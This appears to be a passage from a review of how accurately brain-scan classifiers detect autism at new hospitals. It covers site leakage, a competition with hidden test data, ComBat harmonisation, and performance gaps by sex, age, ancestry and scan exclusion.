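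The way data are split into training and test sets can change measured accuracy considerably. *A Hybrid Spatial Statistical Learning Framework for Individualized Probability Estimation* (2026) calls for holding out whole sites because a random split can put scans from the same scanner in both sets. In its developers' tests, the Brain Network Transformer, a neural network for connectivity data, reached an AUC of 0.802 on a random split of ABIDE. When Mohammadpour, Shaeri and Middel retrained it for *PsyDrift* (2026) and held out each site in turn, the AUC was 0.701. The two teams may have used different participants and settings, so the split may not explain the whole gap.

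A small test group makes an accuracy figure less reliable. In *Beyond Anatomy*, Madani, Khan and colleagues (2026) traced a 95.0% accuracy on ABIDE I to a single split with only 60 people in the test group, three of whom the model misclassified. In a separate analysis of 1,035 people, with different image processing, their graph neural network was right 58.3% of the time and an ordinary support vector machine 69.4%. Luck in drawing the 60 people cannot fully explain the difference, because a classifier with a true accuracy of 70% would get at least 57 of 60 right less than once in 100,000 tries. Another weakness Madani and colleagues name is that their correction for site differences took people's diagnoses into account.

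### Results at held-out sites in 2026

Hasan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran one of the cleanest recent tests in *M2LG-DG*. They designed their network for depression, then retrained it on ABIDE without changing its settings. Before training any model on ABIDE, they chose to hold out New York University (171 people) and a site in Utah (61 people), based only on size. They kept each site out of training, monitoring and the choice of settings. The AUC was 0.69 in New York and 0.74 in Utah, and the accuracy was 64% and 67%. In New York, the network missed 45% of the autistic people.

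The study ran the same test on thirteen other published methods, whose AUCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.69 in New York and from 0.61 to 0.72 in Utah. The new network also received each person's age, sex and three IQ scores, so its small lead does not show that it reads scans better.

Hasan and colleagues used the same 116-region atlas as the Plymouth study and the same numbers of participants from ABIDE I (408 autistic and 476 comparison), so the two teams almost certainly analysed the same people. The Plymouth network was 98.2% accurate when the test people came from the same sites as the training people. None of the fourteen methods was more than 67% accurate at either held-out site. Holding out sites makes the task harder, but the Brain Network Transformer's fall in AUC from 0.802 to 0.701 is equivalent to losing only about eight percentage points of accuracy, using the conversion given earlier.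 The gap between the Plymouth result and the held-out results is more than thirty points, which makes leakage in the Plymouth study more likely.

Mohammadpour and colleagues reported a higher figure. They used data from 1,102 people in ABIDE I and held out each of its 20 samples in turn (some universities supplied more than one). Their network compressed each person's 19,900 connections to 128 numbers and classified people from those. The AUC averaged 0.798 across the sites, but it was 0.751 when they pooled everyone's scores and calculated a single AUC.

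The average of the sites' AUCs and the pooled AUC measure different things. Suppose that at site A an autistic person scores 0.9 and a comparison participant 0.7, while at site B the scores are 0.5 and 0.3. The autistic person scores higher at each site, so the AUC is 1 at both sites and the average is 1. But the autistic person at site B scores lower than the comparison participant at site A, so the pooled AUC, calculated across all four possible pairs, is 0.75. No single cut-off separates the groups at both sites. A clinic that could set its own cut-off from local data might reasonably look at the average, but one that used the developers' cut-off should look at the pooled AUC.

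Averaging across sites also gives a site with 30 people as much weight as New York University, which had 184. The AUC ranged from 0.68 to 0.94 between sites, and some of that variation must be due to chance.

There are two further reasons to treat 0.798 as a little high. Mohammadpour and colleagues chose their settings using the same held-out-site tests that produced the figure. And when they restricted the analysis to the 980 people who had a structural scan as well, the functional network's AUC fell to 0.750. Leaving out about a tenth of the participants lowered the AUC by about as much as the network had gained over logistic regression, a standard linear method that had an AUC of 0.747 on the full dataset.

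Other new methods have brought modest gains. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Site Agreement*, tested a method on held-out sites in ABIDE and three other datasets. It looks for patterns that agree across sites and also reappear when the software recalculates connectivity within the same scan. Its accuracy was at most 3.8% higher than that of competing methods in relative terms, or less than three percentage points above a method that is right 70% of the time.

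### The strongest contrary result

Rahman, Shojaee-Mend and Hatamikia (2026), in *Multimodal Connectome Fusion via Cross-Attention for Autism Spectrum Disorder Classification*, reported an average accuracy of 82.0% across 17 held-out sites of ABIDE I. Three earlier methods they used for comparison averaged 63.8%, 64.7% and 74.2%. Their method reached 84.4% with a random split, so holding out sites lowered its accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points. If the result is sound, it is by far the best performance by a scan-based classifier at unfamiliar sites.

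The method uses a population graph, a network in which each point is a person. Links are stronger between people who are alike in age, sex and scanning site, and the exact weighting is learned during training. The classifier blends each person's measurements with those of the people they are linked to, repeating this several times before classifying them. Rahman and colleagues built one graph from functional scans and one from structural scans, then combined the results.

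This design makes it harder to keep test people separate, because the classifier must place a person in the graph before it can classify them. Rahman and colleagues sensibly used only the training people in each round to choose the 2,400 most useful measurements of each kind and to build the graph, but they do not explain how the test people then joined it. If a whole site joined at once, its members would be strongly linked, and each person's result would draw on the others' scans. The classifier would then have information about what a typical scan from the new scanner looks like, though not about anyone's diagnosis. It would lack this information for the first patient at a hospital, who would have no neighbours from the same site.

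The choice of settings is a more serious concern. Rahman and colleagues trained every model for 300 rounds with four graph layers, but they do not describe using a separate group of people to choose these values. If they chose them by comparing accuracy on the held-out sites, data from those sites influenced which model was selected. They do not report doing this.

Rahman and colleagues' results for individual sites are also hard to reconcile with other work. They report 91.9% accuracy for New York University, where Hasan and colleagues obtained 63.7% with a network that also had people's ages and IQs. Mohammadpour and colleagues had an AUC of 0.78 there, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 71%. At Trinity College Dublin, Rahman and colleagues report 95.5%, their best result, but it was one of Mohammadpour and colleagues' two hardest sites, with an AUC of 0.68. The structural scans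 probably do not account for the difference, because adding them raised Mohammadpour and colleagues' AUC by only 0.002.

None of this proves an error, and a better method could be more accurate at every site. Rahman and colleagues could answer most of the doubts by adding the held-out people to the graph one at a time, so that no test person influenced another, and by applying the finished classifier, unchanged, to a dataset other than ABIDE I.

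### A competition with hidden test data

Even with good intentions, researchers who have the test data can reuse them until a method happens to work. One remedy is for somebody else to hold the test data. Traut and colleagues ran a competition this way from 1 May to 1 July 2018, and it produced the best-controlled accuracy estimate of its time.

In one competition, the organisers gave entrants anatomical measurements and functional signals from 1,150 people in ABIDE, 549 of them autistic, and kept back a private set of 967 people, 398 of them autistic. Entrants sent in their code, and the organisers' server trained it on the public data and scored it on the private data. The event attracted 146 people, and 61 teams submitted 589 models. Each team chose one final model, and the ten that scored best on the private data won money.

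Still, many models were less accurate than their scores on the public data suggested. Those with an AUC above 0.8 on the public data fell below that level on the private data, whereas those that scored between 0.6 and 0.8 did about equally well on both. Between May and July, scores on the public data rose without a comparable rise on the private data. Traut and colleagues think competitors had adjusted their models to noise in the public scans. Scores dropped most for complex neural networks, and most of the winners used simple linear methods.

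The organisers then blended the ten best models into one predictor, which had an AUC of 0.80 on the private data. At one cut-off it flagged 88% of the autistic people but also half of the comparison participants. At a much stricter cut-off it flagged 25% of the autistic people and 3% of the comparison participants. The AUC was 0.79 with functional scans alone and 0.66 with anatomical scans alone. The 0.80 is slightly inflated because the organisers picked the ten models for their scores on the same private data.

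Most of the improvement came from simply changing the brain atlas. The starter model that the organisers gave every team divided the brain into 39 regions and had an AUC of 0.716. Replacing its atlas with one of 249 regions raised this to 0.790. The best submission in the competition scored 0.799.

Most of the private data came from ABIDE, with much the same mix of sites as the public data, so for those people the test was a random split with a hidden test set. The only test at a new site used a group from the Robert Debré Hospital in Paris, whose scanner had half the magnetic field strength of the others. The organisers found afterwards that 56 of the 247 Paris participants were also in ABIDE. Removing them and recalculating the results changed the order of the ten winners somewhat. The median AUC of the winning models was 0.81 in Paris and 0.77 on the rest of the private data.

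Good accuracy on such a different scanner is encouraging, but the autistic and comparison groups may have been easier to tell apart because they differed in age. In the public data, both groups averaged about 17 years. In the private data, the autistic group averaged 14.6 and the comparison group 20.6, probably because the Paris volunteers were much older than the Paris patients.

After the competition, the organisers tested the blended predictor on 360 autistic and 268 non-autistic people from EU-AIMS, the European project. The AUC fell to 0.72. This drop is too large to be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for a group of that size is about 0.68 to 0.76. With the best cut-off, accuracy would fall from about 72% to 66%. Traut and colleagues suspect that differences in IQ were responsible. Mean IQ was 99 in the autistic EU-AIMS participants and 104 in the others, compared with 106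 and 113 in the public data. They did not test this explanation, and the European sites also differed in scanners and recruitment.

They also retrained the winning models on different-sized subsets of the public data, and the AUC was still rising when they used all of it. They extended the curve and estimated an AUC of 0.83 with 10,000 people. They concluded that the number of participants limits accuracy more than the variety among autistic people does, because adding sites with different recruitment policies kept improving the result.

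Their own figures give some reason for caution about relying on larger samples. An AUC of 0.83 corresponds to about 75% accuracy, so nearly nine times as many participants would add about three percentage points, whereas accuracy fell by about six points on the European data. An AUC of 0.83 would also fall short of the 0.88 that corresponds to 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. More varied data might improve a classifier's accuracy at new sites as well as familiar ones, but the 0.83 estimate is for the private data, most of which came from ABIDE.

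### Finished classifiers on a second dataset

Mohammadpour and colleagues also ran a locked test, in which they trained their classifier on all of ABIDE I, froze it, and applied it to 847 people from 17 sites in ABIDE II. The AUC was 0.74. Because this figure pools everyone's scores, it should be compared with the pooled AUC of 0.751 on ABIDE I, which is only slightly higher.

ABIDE II is not an entirely independent test, however, because several universities, including New York University, contributed to both it and ABIDE I. Mohammadpour and colleagues do not discuss this overlap or say whether they checked for people who took part in both. A person's connectivity pattern is almost unique, so even a few repeated participants could raise the score. A test on EU-AIMS or a Japanese dataset would avoid the problem.

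The same team calculated an "anomaly score", which measures how far a person's pattern lies from that of typical comparison participants. Its AUC was 0.69 on ABIDE II, lower than the classifier's. They then applied both to ADHD-200, which includes 362 people with ADHD and 585 without. The classifier, trained only to detect autism, separated these groups with an AUC of 0.63, and the anomaly score with 0.61. The researchers present this as preliminary evidence that their method transfers between disorders. In a clinic, it would be a drawback because children with ADHD would tend to get higher autism scores than other children.

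Itahashi, Yamashita and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable and transportable resting-state neural signatures*, trained their classifier on resting-state scans of 180 autistic and 550 non-autistic Japanese adults. They used no ABIDE data for training, so all of ABIDE was available for testing. Each person's scans contained 71,631 connections, and the researchers used LASSO, a method that selects a subset of connections by setting most weights to zero. They trained 100 classifiers on different parts of the data, averaged the outputs for each person, and classified the person as autistic if the average exceeded 0.5.

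| People tested | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training dataset, by cross-validation | 0.84 | 76% |
| New Japanese adults | 0.78 | 72% |
| Adults in ABIDE (United States and Belgium) | 0.70 | 62% |
| Adolescents aged 12 to 17 | 0.71 | 66% |
| Children under 12 | 0.66 | 61% |
| Healthy Brain Network, mainly children and adolescents | 0.70 | 62% |

The classifier tended to do worse the more the test participants differed from the Japanese adults in the training data. The new Japanese adults differed least. An earlier version of the paper, *Generalizable neuromarker for autism spectrum disorder across imaging sites and developmental stages*, describes them as 22 autistic and 38 comparison participants scanned at Showa University in Tokyo, which had also supplied autistic adults for the training data. This group therefore did not test the classifier at a new institution. The AUC in that version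 was 0.81, and because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.69 to 0.93. The published figure of 0.78 is well within that range.

The ABIDE adults are the better test of accuracy at a new site. The earlier version included 54 autistic and 67 comparison participants, none of whom could have been in the Japanese training data. At the fixed cut-off, the classifier correctly identified 67% of the autistic adults and correctly classified 58% of the comparison group as non-autistic, compared with 76% and 75% in cross-validation.

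For children, the classifier was no more accurate than a program that always answered "not autism." The earlier version had 119 autistic and 202 comparison children, so that program would have been right 63% of the time, compared with 61% for the classifier. The AUC of 0.66 shows that the classifier's scores still separated the two groups somewhat better than chance.

Itahashi and colleagues also measured the group difference for every connection in each dataset and compared the results with those from the training data. The correlation was 0.35 for the new Japanese adults, 0.16 for the ABIDE adults and 0.02 for the children. These weak correlations fit the finding by Cao, Fornito and colleagues that maps of brain anatomy in autism agree poorly from site to site.

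The best evidence of a shared pattern comes from the 141 connections that the classifier relied on most consistently. For 41 of them, the difference between autistic and comparison participants went in the same direction in all six datasets. We would expect about 14 if these connections were no more consistent than the rest of the brain.

Itahashi and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy in ABIDE and the Healthy Brain Network partly to ethnic diversity. Scanners, recruitment and diagnostic habits also differ between the countries involved, and the tests cannot easily separate these possible causes.

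The classifier flagged more than half of people with schizophrenia. It also flagged 58% of people with ADHD, who had been scanned at Showa University with the same protocol as some of the training participants. It flagged 63% of autistic people among the new Japanese adults, so a positive result would do little to distinguish autism from ADHD.

### How harmonisation works

Itahashi and colleagues corrected their scans for differences between sites before classifying them. Harmonisation of this kind is common in the field, and the most popular method is ComBat, which statisticians first developed for measurements of gene activity. For each connection, it works roughly as follows:

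1. Estimate how the connection varies with characteristics the researchers want to preserve, such as age and sex, and set that variation aside.
2. Calculate each site's average and spread in what remains.
3. Adjust these estimates using the site's other connections. A site with 20 people gives a poor estimate for any single connection, so ComBat pulls each estimate towards the typical shift for that site.
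4. Subtract the site's shift from each person's value, and rescale the values so that every site has the same spread.
5. Add back the variation due to age and sex.

Suppose that a connection averages 0.30 at hospital A with a standard deviation of 0.10, and 0.42 at hospital B with a standard deviation of 0.15. The hospitals scanned equal numbers of similar people, so the overall average is 0.36 and the common standard deviation is about 0.13. A person at hospital B with a value of 0.57 is one standard deviation above the local average, and the corrected value is 0.36 + 0.13 = 0.49. A person at hospital A with a value of 0.40 is also one standard deviation above average, and also gets 0.49. (The example leaves out steps 1, 3 and 5.)

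The correction seems to help. Without it, Itahashi and colleagues' AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.64 for the ABIDE adults and from 0.78 to 0.75 for the new Japanese adults.

### How harmonisation can leak

Calculating the correction from the training and test participants together is a form of leakage, but it did little harm in Rosenblatt and colleagues' experiments or in the October 2026 audit.

Using people's diagnoses in the correction is a bigger problem, though researchers have a good reason to do it. If 80% of the people at one site are autistic and 20% at another, the sites' averages should differ even if their scanners are identical, and a correction that made the averages equal would erase part of the real difference. So researchers include diagnosis, along with age and sex, among the characteristics whose effects ComBat preserves. ComBat then estimates how autistic people differ from the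 others and keeps the difference between the sites that their proportions of autistic people would produce.

If the site correction uses the test participants' diagnoses, it shifts their site's data according to the proportion who are autistic. A classifier that has learned the same pattern can then give people at a site with more autistic participants higher scores, partly because of their diagnoses rather than anything in their own scans. This raises measured accuracy only slightly if all sites have similar proportions of autistic people, but can raise it more if they do not.

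Itahashi and colleagues harmonised the training and validation data separately, which kept the test scans out of the training. But they included diagnosis among the characteristics to preserve in both, so the correction of the test scans used the diagnoses the classifier was supposed to predict. A clinic could not apply the same correction, because it would need to know each patient's diagnosis before using the tool. Their results without harmonisation do not have this problem. A new clinic could probably expect performance between the results with and without harmonisation, which is 0.64 to 0.70 for the ABIDE adults and 0.75 to 0.78 for the Japanese adults.

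### Why a new hospital may need reference scans

A hospital that has just installed a classifier has no local average to subtract. It cannot calculate one from its first patient, because an unusual value could come from either the patient or the scanner.

A hospital could correct for its scanner without any diagnoses by scanning a few dozen patients and matching their average score to the training average. But its patients will not have the same mix of diagnoses as the training data. Suppose a classifier has an AUC of 0.80 and a cut-off that gives 72% sensitivity and 72% specificity. Suppose also that 25% of the training participants were autistic, about the proportion in the Japanese data, and that 60% of the hospital's patients are. The hospital's average score should then be higher than the training average by 0.35 × 1.19 = 0.42 standard deviations. A correction that makes the two averages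 equal removes this real difference along with any scanner effect, lowering everyone's score by 0.42. Sensitivity falls to 57% and specificity rises to 84%. The AUC at that hospital stays at 0.80, so a study that reported only the AUC would miss the problem.

The hospital can calculate the correction from reference scans alone, using volunteers who resemble the comparison participants in the training data, and then apply it to its patients. It has to scan enough volunteers to make the correction accurate. With 25 volunteers, the typical error in the average score is 1/√25 = 0.2 standard deviations, and an error of that size in either direction would put the sensitivity at 65% or 79% instead of 72%. With 100 volunteers, the range would be 69% to 76%. A children's clinic would have to scan child volunteers, since connectivity changes with age. The hospital would probably have to repeat the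 work after replacing or upgrading its scanner.

There is some support for the view that a classifier trained on enough different scanners may not need correction with local scans. Mohammadpour and colleagues applied their classifier to ABIDE II with its ABIDE I settings unchanged, and it kept nearly all of its pooled accuracy. The challenge's models also did well in Paris, on a kind of scanner that was not in their training data. But both teams reported these results as AUCs, which do not show whether the developers' cut-off still gave the intended balance of missed cases and false alarms. Developers could test whether a tool works from the first patient at a new site by fixing the cut-off in advance and reporting sensitivity and specificity separately for each new site, without using local scans for correction.

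## Performance by age and sex, and in people missing from the data

A classifier could keep its overall accuracy at a new hospital and still do badly for some of the patients there. Subgroup performance is a classifier's sensitivity, specificity or AUC for one group of people, such as women, children under 12 or people with an intellectual disability. An overall figure weights each subgroup by the number of people tested, so a small subgroup has little effect on it.

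Suppose researchers test a classifier on 200 autistic people, 170 male and 30 female, which is roughly the mix in most studies. It identifies 136 of the males (80%) and 15 of the females (50%). Its overall sensitivity is 151 / 200 = 75.5%, almost the same as the 76.0% that Schielen and colleagues found across the field. At an adult clinic that diagnosed as many women as men, its sensitivity would be 65%.

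### Who is in the data

In the experiments pooled by Schielen and colleagues that reported sex, only 16.2% of participants were female. ABIDE I, the source of the Plymouth sample, is about 85% male. The counts in the table come from Traut and colleagues, except for the last row, which comes from Zeevi and colleagues.

| Dataset | Autistic people | Female, autistic group | Female, comparison group |
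|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge, public data | 549 | 78 (14%) | 25% |
| Challenge, private data | 398 | 47 (12%) | 32% |
| EU-AIMS | 360 | 97 (27%) | 35% |
| American population study | 118 | 21 (18%) | 51% |

These proportions partly reflect who gets a diagnosis. Clinicians diagnose about four males for every female, so a dataset in which 20% of the autistic people were female would match current diagnosis rates. Loth notes that the true ratio of males to females may be lower, because autism can look different in females.

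Researchers' choices reduce the number of females further. *Differently different* (2024), a commentary on the neuroscience of autism in females, cites a survey of more than 100 studies of the social brain, of which 45% tested only males and another 24% included just one or two females. In *Inter-individual heterogeneity of functional brain networks in children with autism spectrum disorder* (2022), researchers using ABIDE excluded all girls because they made up less than 10% of the data. Excluding girls makes a sample more uniform but leaves later researchers with even less data on them. The EU-AIMS researchers recruited one female for every three males, which is why the project has more autistic females than either part of the challenge data.

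Young children are also missing. The youngest person in ABIDE is five, well past the age when American paediatricians screen for autism. Loth explains that the EU-AIMS team left out preschoolers because it was not confident it could scan them. Apart from the studies of infant siblings, researchers have little scan data on toddlers.

People with intellectual disability are also rare in the data. Loth cites estimates implying that 17 to 39% of people now diagnosed with autism have an intellectual disability, a far higher share than in ABIDE. About 18% of the EU-AIMS sample had a mild intellectual disability, but the project did not aim to recruit people with a severe one.

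### Sex differences in diagnosis

The diagnoses that a classifier learns from may be less reliable for girls and women. *Systematic Review of Autism in Women* (2026) cites several studies of the standard instruments. In one, repetitive behaviour predicted diagnosis less strongly in girls than in boys, while emotional and behavioural difficulties predicted it more strongly. In another, girls needed greater developmental delays or more symptoms overall to pass the cut-off on a common screening questionnaire. The ADOS also appears less sensitive in young girls. According to *Autism, thy name is man* (2023), females must generally have more additional difficulties than males to receive a diagnosis.

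The autistic females in a dataset are probably not typical of all autistic females. The comparison group could also include some autistic females whom clinicians missed, although this should be rarer among screened volunteers than among clinic patients.

Missed diagnoses can make a good classifier look worse than it is. Suppose that a clinic assesses 100 girls, of whom 40 are autistic, and diagnoses 30 of the 40. A classifier flags 80% of the autistic girls and 10% of the other 60. It therefore flags 24 girls with a diagnosis, 8 whom the clinic missed and 6 who are not autistic. The researchers count the 8 as false alarms, so the measured specificity is 56 / 70 = 80%, although the true figure is 90%. If the classifier had missed those 8 girls too, its measured specificity would have risen to 64 / 70 = 91%.

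### Sex differences in the brain

The patterns of brain connectivity associated with autism may also differ between males and females. *Sex Differences in Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2022) describes a study of 129 autistic males and 28 autistic females. Connections between the precuneus, a region towards the back of the brain, and parts of the cerebellum and frontal cortex were stronger in autistic males than in other males, but weaker in autistic females than in other females.

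If this result is right, a linear classifier trained mostly on males would make systematic mistakes about females. Suppose that autism raises the strength of a connection by 0.2 standard deviations in males and lowers it by 0.2 in females. In a training set with 85% males, the average difference is 0.85 × 0.2 − 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the classifier gives the connection a positive weight. This raises the scores of autistic males and lowers those of autistic females. However, the study included only 28 autistic females, so the reversal could be due to chance.

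Supekar, de los Angeles and colleagues (2022) looked for such differences in a larger sample in *Deep learning identifies robust gender differences in functional brain organization*. They trained a neural network to tell females from males using functional scans of 678 autistic people from ABIDE and Stanford University. It was 86.0% accurate in cross-validation and, without further training, 83.4% accurate on 95 autistic people from the Healthy Brain Network, the New York project.

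These figures are less impressive than they seem, because most autistic participants are male. In the challenge's public data, drawn from ABIDE, 86% of the autistic people were male, so a program that always answered "male" would have been right 86% of the time. The proportion was probably a little lower in Supekar and colleagues' sample, since they added the Stanford scans to get more females. *Population heterogeneity in clinical cohorts affects the predictive accuracy of brain imaging* (Benkarim, Paquola and colleagues, 2022) used a Healthy Brain Network sample in which 79% of the autistic participants were male. The network's advantage over always answering "male" may therefore be only a few percentage points. It did recognise some females, because its average precision (the share of its answers of each kind that were right) was 0.86, higher than a program that always answered "male"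 could achieve.

Supekar and colleagues also tested whether the network had learned ordinary sex differences. It classified the sex of 976 non-autistic people with only 66.7% accuracy, while a new network trained on that group reached 77.8%. They conclude that sex differences in brain organisation differ between autistic and non-autistic people. Activity in the primary motor cortex was related to the severity of repetitive behaviour in females but not in males.

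Loth reports that the EU-AIMS team likewise found that some effects of autism on brain function differed by sex. This evidence gives developers good reason to test a classifier separately in females. It does not show whether, or by how much, a classifier trained mainly on males would perform worse in females, because neither team measured diagnostic accuracy separately for each sex.

### Sex as a shortcut

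A classifier can have a pooled AUC above 0.50 even if it cannot distinguish autistic from non-autistic people of the same sex. In the challenge's private data, 88% of the autistic people were male, compared with 68% of the comparison group. A program that scored every male 1 and every female 0 would have an AUC of 0.5 + (0.88 − 0.68) / 2 = 0.60, but an AUC of 0.50 within each sex. It would flag all 351 autistic males and none of the 47 autistic females.

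A brain scan contains some information about sex, so a classifier could learn part of this shortcut without being told anyone's sex. The challenge's winning models did not depend on it much, since adding age and sex to the scans raised their AUC only from 0.79 to 0.80. Zeevi and colleagues removed the shortcut by matching the two groups by sex. Their models had an AUC of 0.59 from scans alone, compared with 0.66 from sleep, growth and early medical history. Matching cannot be the only reason for the low AUC from scans, because the children came from the general population and their parents reported the diagnoses.

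### Classifiers tested across age and sex

Few researchers have trained an autism classifier on one age group or sex and tested it on another. In the clearest example, Itahashi and colleagues trained a classifier on adults and found that it did worse in children. Age could cause such a drop because brain connections change during development.

*Bias in machine learning models can be significantly mitigated by careful training* (2023) reports the AUC by group for neural networks trained on brain measurements to detect Alzheimer's disease, schizophrenia and autism. The AUC for autism was only 0.572, and it differed significantly by sex, age and race. It was lower in people under 20, although they were not the smallest age group, so having more training data from a group does not guarantee that a classifier will work well in it. The paper describes training methods that reduce such gaps, but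 an autism classifier this close to chance would be of little use to any group even without the gaps.

Benkarim and colleagues studied how a classifier performs as the people tested become less like the people in the training data. They combined each person's age, sex and scanning site into one number, the probability that someone with those characteristics was in the autistic group. They sorted 290 ABIDE participants from four sites into ten bands by this number, trained a linear classifier on functional connectivity in five bands, and tested it on each of the others. They repeated this for all 252 possible sets of five training bands.

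The AUC fell as the test band became less like the training bands (correlation −0.67). For the most similar bands, the classifier correctly identified about 66% of the autistic participants and 70% of the comparison group. For the least similar, it labelled most people "not autism" and missed about 76% of the autistic participants. The paper reports these errors as false positives, but its figures are consistent only if they are missed cases. Correcting the scans for age, sex and site beforehand weakened the correlation only slightly, to between −0.54 and −0.60.

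Only five of the 290 ABIDE participants were female, so these results are about age and site. In 126 people from the Healthy Brain Network, 36% of them female, the classifier did better on less similar people, unlike in ABIDE. When Benkarim and colleagues analysed males and females separately, it did worse on less similar people in both groups, as it had in ABIDE. The reversal in the mixed group shows that researchers cannot use tests on males to predict how a classifier will behave in a mixed clinic. The method combines age, sex and site, so it cannot measure their separate effects.

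Training on equal numbers of each sex may not be enough to make a classifier work equally well for both. *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* (2023) describes a neural network trained on 432 people, balanced by age and sex. Its balanced accuracy was 88% in women and 79% in men, although the two groups were equally ill. *Spectral Analysis of Light-Adapted Electroretinograms in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2024) reports a gap in the other direction for an autism test that uses the eye's electrical response to flashes of light rather than MRI, with a best AUC of 0.93 for males and 0.77 for females.

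Accuracy need not differ between the sexes. *Systematic Review of Autism in Women* cites two studies of other AI-based systems that found no significant difference. However, a test with few females can easily miss a real one.

### Country and ancestry

ABIDE's sites are in North America and Europe, so most autism classifiers have been trained on people who live there. *Sampling inequalities affect generalization of neuroimaging-based diagnostic classifiers in psychiatry* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 476 psychiatric studies with 118,137 participants, including 99 studies of autism. Across all conditions, China supplied the most participants (14,869), followed by the United States (12,024) and Germany (4,330). No study had trained a classifier on people in Africa.

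Chen and colleagues used a Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly countries contributed participants. The coefficient is 0 if every country contributes equally and approaches 1 if one country contributes everyone, and they found a value of 0.81. They also found that classifiers averaged 82.7% accuracy when researchers trained and tested them in the same country, but 72.8% when researchers tested them in a different one.

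The ten-point gap covers all psychiatric diagnoses and compares different studies, not the same classifiers tested on both domestic and foreign data. Teams that collect data abroad may also be more careful about leakage, which would lower their reported accuracy. The comparison therefore supports testing classifiers abroad, but it does not show that testing on foreign data itself lowers accuracy by ten points.

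*A small number of abnormal brain connections predicts adult autism spectrum disorder* (2016) describes a classifier trained on 181 Japanese adults that uses only 16 brain connections. It was 85% accurate in Japan and 75% accurate in a more ethnically diverse group in the United States. A later Japanese classifier by Itahashi and colleagues generalized less well, with 62% accuracy on ABIDE adults. Neither result shows that ancestry affects the scans, because much else differed between the countries.

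To isolate the effect of ancestry, researchers would need to scan people from different backgrounds at the same sites. Zeevi and colleagues' data come close to this, because the American population study recruited a diverse group of children and recorded their ethnicity. But although the study included nearly 12,000 children, only 118 autistic children remained after exclusions. About 14 of them were Black and one was Asian, which is too few to answer the question.

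*Artificial intelligence, autism care, and health equity* (2026), a public health review, also warns that an AI system's output may look objective, which can make a biased result harder for a family or clinician to challenge. A parent can tell a psychologist that a child avoids eye contact out of politeness, but has no similar way to explain a connectivity score.

### How many people a subgroup test needs

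The 95% confidence interval for a sensitivity s, measured in n autistic people, extends by approximately this much on either side:

1.96 × √[s(1 − s) / n]

For a sensitivity of 75% among the 47 autistic females in the challenge's private data, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 47) = 0.12. The true sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 63% to 87%, which means the classifier could miss anywhere from about one in eight autistic females to more than a third.

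A developer who expects a sensitivity of 85% and wants to estimate it to within 5 percentage points needs 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05² = 196 autistic females. At a clinic that diagnoses autism in 60% of the women it assesses, the developer would have to recruit about 330 referred women. A dataset with ABIDE's mix of sexes, about 15% female, would need about 1,300 autistic people to include 196 females. The challenge's public and private data together included 947 autistic people.

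Showing that a classifier works equally well for both sexes is harder still. If its true sensitivity were 85% in males and 75% in females, researchers would need about 250 autistic people of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 47 females, they would usually miss it. A finding of "no significant difference between the sexes" means little without a confidence interval for the difference.

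The same calculation applies to every group that a developer wants to make a claim about. For the same precision, a study would need about 200 autistic participants in each group, including children under six, people with an intellectual disability and people of each major ancestry. Some people would count towards more than one group, but a claim about girls under six would need about 200 autistic girls of that age.

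### People without a usable scan

Most studies report accuracy only for people who can lie still in a scanner and whose scans researchers keep. Nebel, Lidstone and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for motion in resting-state fMRI*, measured how much these exclusions change the sample. They studied children aged 8 to 13 without intellectual disability who had taken part in research at the Kennedy Krieger Institute in Baltimore. All had practised in a mock scanner beforehand. Complete information was available for 137 autistic and 348 typically developing children.

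Nebel and colleagues applied two common rules for excluding children who moved too much:

- The lenient rule required five minutes of continuous data without a movement of more than 3 mm, or a rotation of more than 3 degrees, between images. It excluded 28.5% of the autistic children and 16.1% of the others.
- The strict rule required an average movement of no more than 0.2 mm, the same limit as in the Plymouth study, and also five minutes of almost motionless data. It excluded 81.0% of the autistic children and 60.1% of the others, which left only 26 autistic children.

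The autistic children who passed the lenient rule tended to be older than those who failed, with milder social difficulties, better motor control and higher intellectual ability. Several of these characteristics were also related to functional connectivity. Discarding scans therefore changes which autistic children a classifier learns from, usually leaving those who are more like the comparison group.

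Nebel and colleagues propose treating the discarded scans as missing data. Their method uses each child's age, diagnosis and test scores to estimate how likely the child was to have a usable scan and what connectivity that scan would probably have shown. It then combines these estimates to correct the group averages. With the correction, 25 connections differed between the groups instead of 8, at a threshold that allows about one in five of the findings to be false. This can improve research on groups, but it cannot give a result for a child who has no usable scan.

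A classifier's accuracy figures should include people who get no result. The next table applies the lenient rule's exclusion rates and the field's average accuracy for usable scans (76.0% sensitivity and 75.7% specificity) to a hypothetical 100 autistic and 100 typically developing children.

| Classifier's output | Autistic (100) | Not autistic (100) |
|---|---|---|
| "Autism" | 54 | 20 |
| "Not autism" | 17 | 64 |
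| No result | 29 | 16 |

A study that left out the last row would report a sensitivity of 76%, but only 54 of the 100 autistic children would get a correct result. If the clinic could score the 29 children without a score, sensitivity would be between 54% and 83%, depending on how many the classifier got right. Under the strict rule, with the same accuracy, only 14 of the 100 would get a correct result.

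The harm from a missing result depends on how the clinic handles it. If the child goes on to an ordinary assessment, the only losses are the family's day and the clinic's scan. If the clinic treats the missing result as "not autism", or moves the child down the waiting list, the harm falls mostly on younger children and those with greater difficulties. In this example, 29 of the 45 children without a result are autistic, so a failed scan slightly raises the probability of autism. A failed scan would be a weaker sign in a real clinic, where many of the non-autistic children have ADHD, because children with more hyperactive symptoms were also more likely to lose their scans in the Baltimore study.

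Failed scans increase the number of people a subgroup study must recruit. If 28.5% of autistic girls had no usable scan, a developer who needed usable scans from 196 autistic girls would have to recruit about 275. If 60% of referred girls were diagnosed with autism, the developer would have to start with about 460 referred girls.

### Equal error rates or equal meaning

Even with enough data on everyone, a classifier generally cannot be fair to two groups in every sense if autism is more common in one of them. Suppose a clinic assesses 100 boys, 60 of them autistic, and 100 girls, 40 of them autistic, using a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity in both sexes. The error rates are the same for boys and girls, but 86% of the boys with a positive result are autistic (48 of 56), compared with 73% of the girls (32 of 44).

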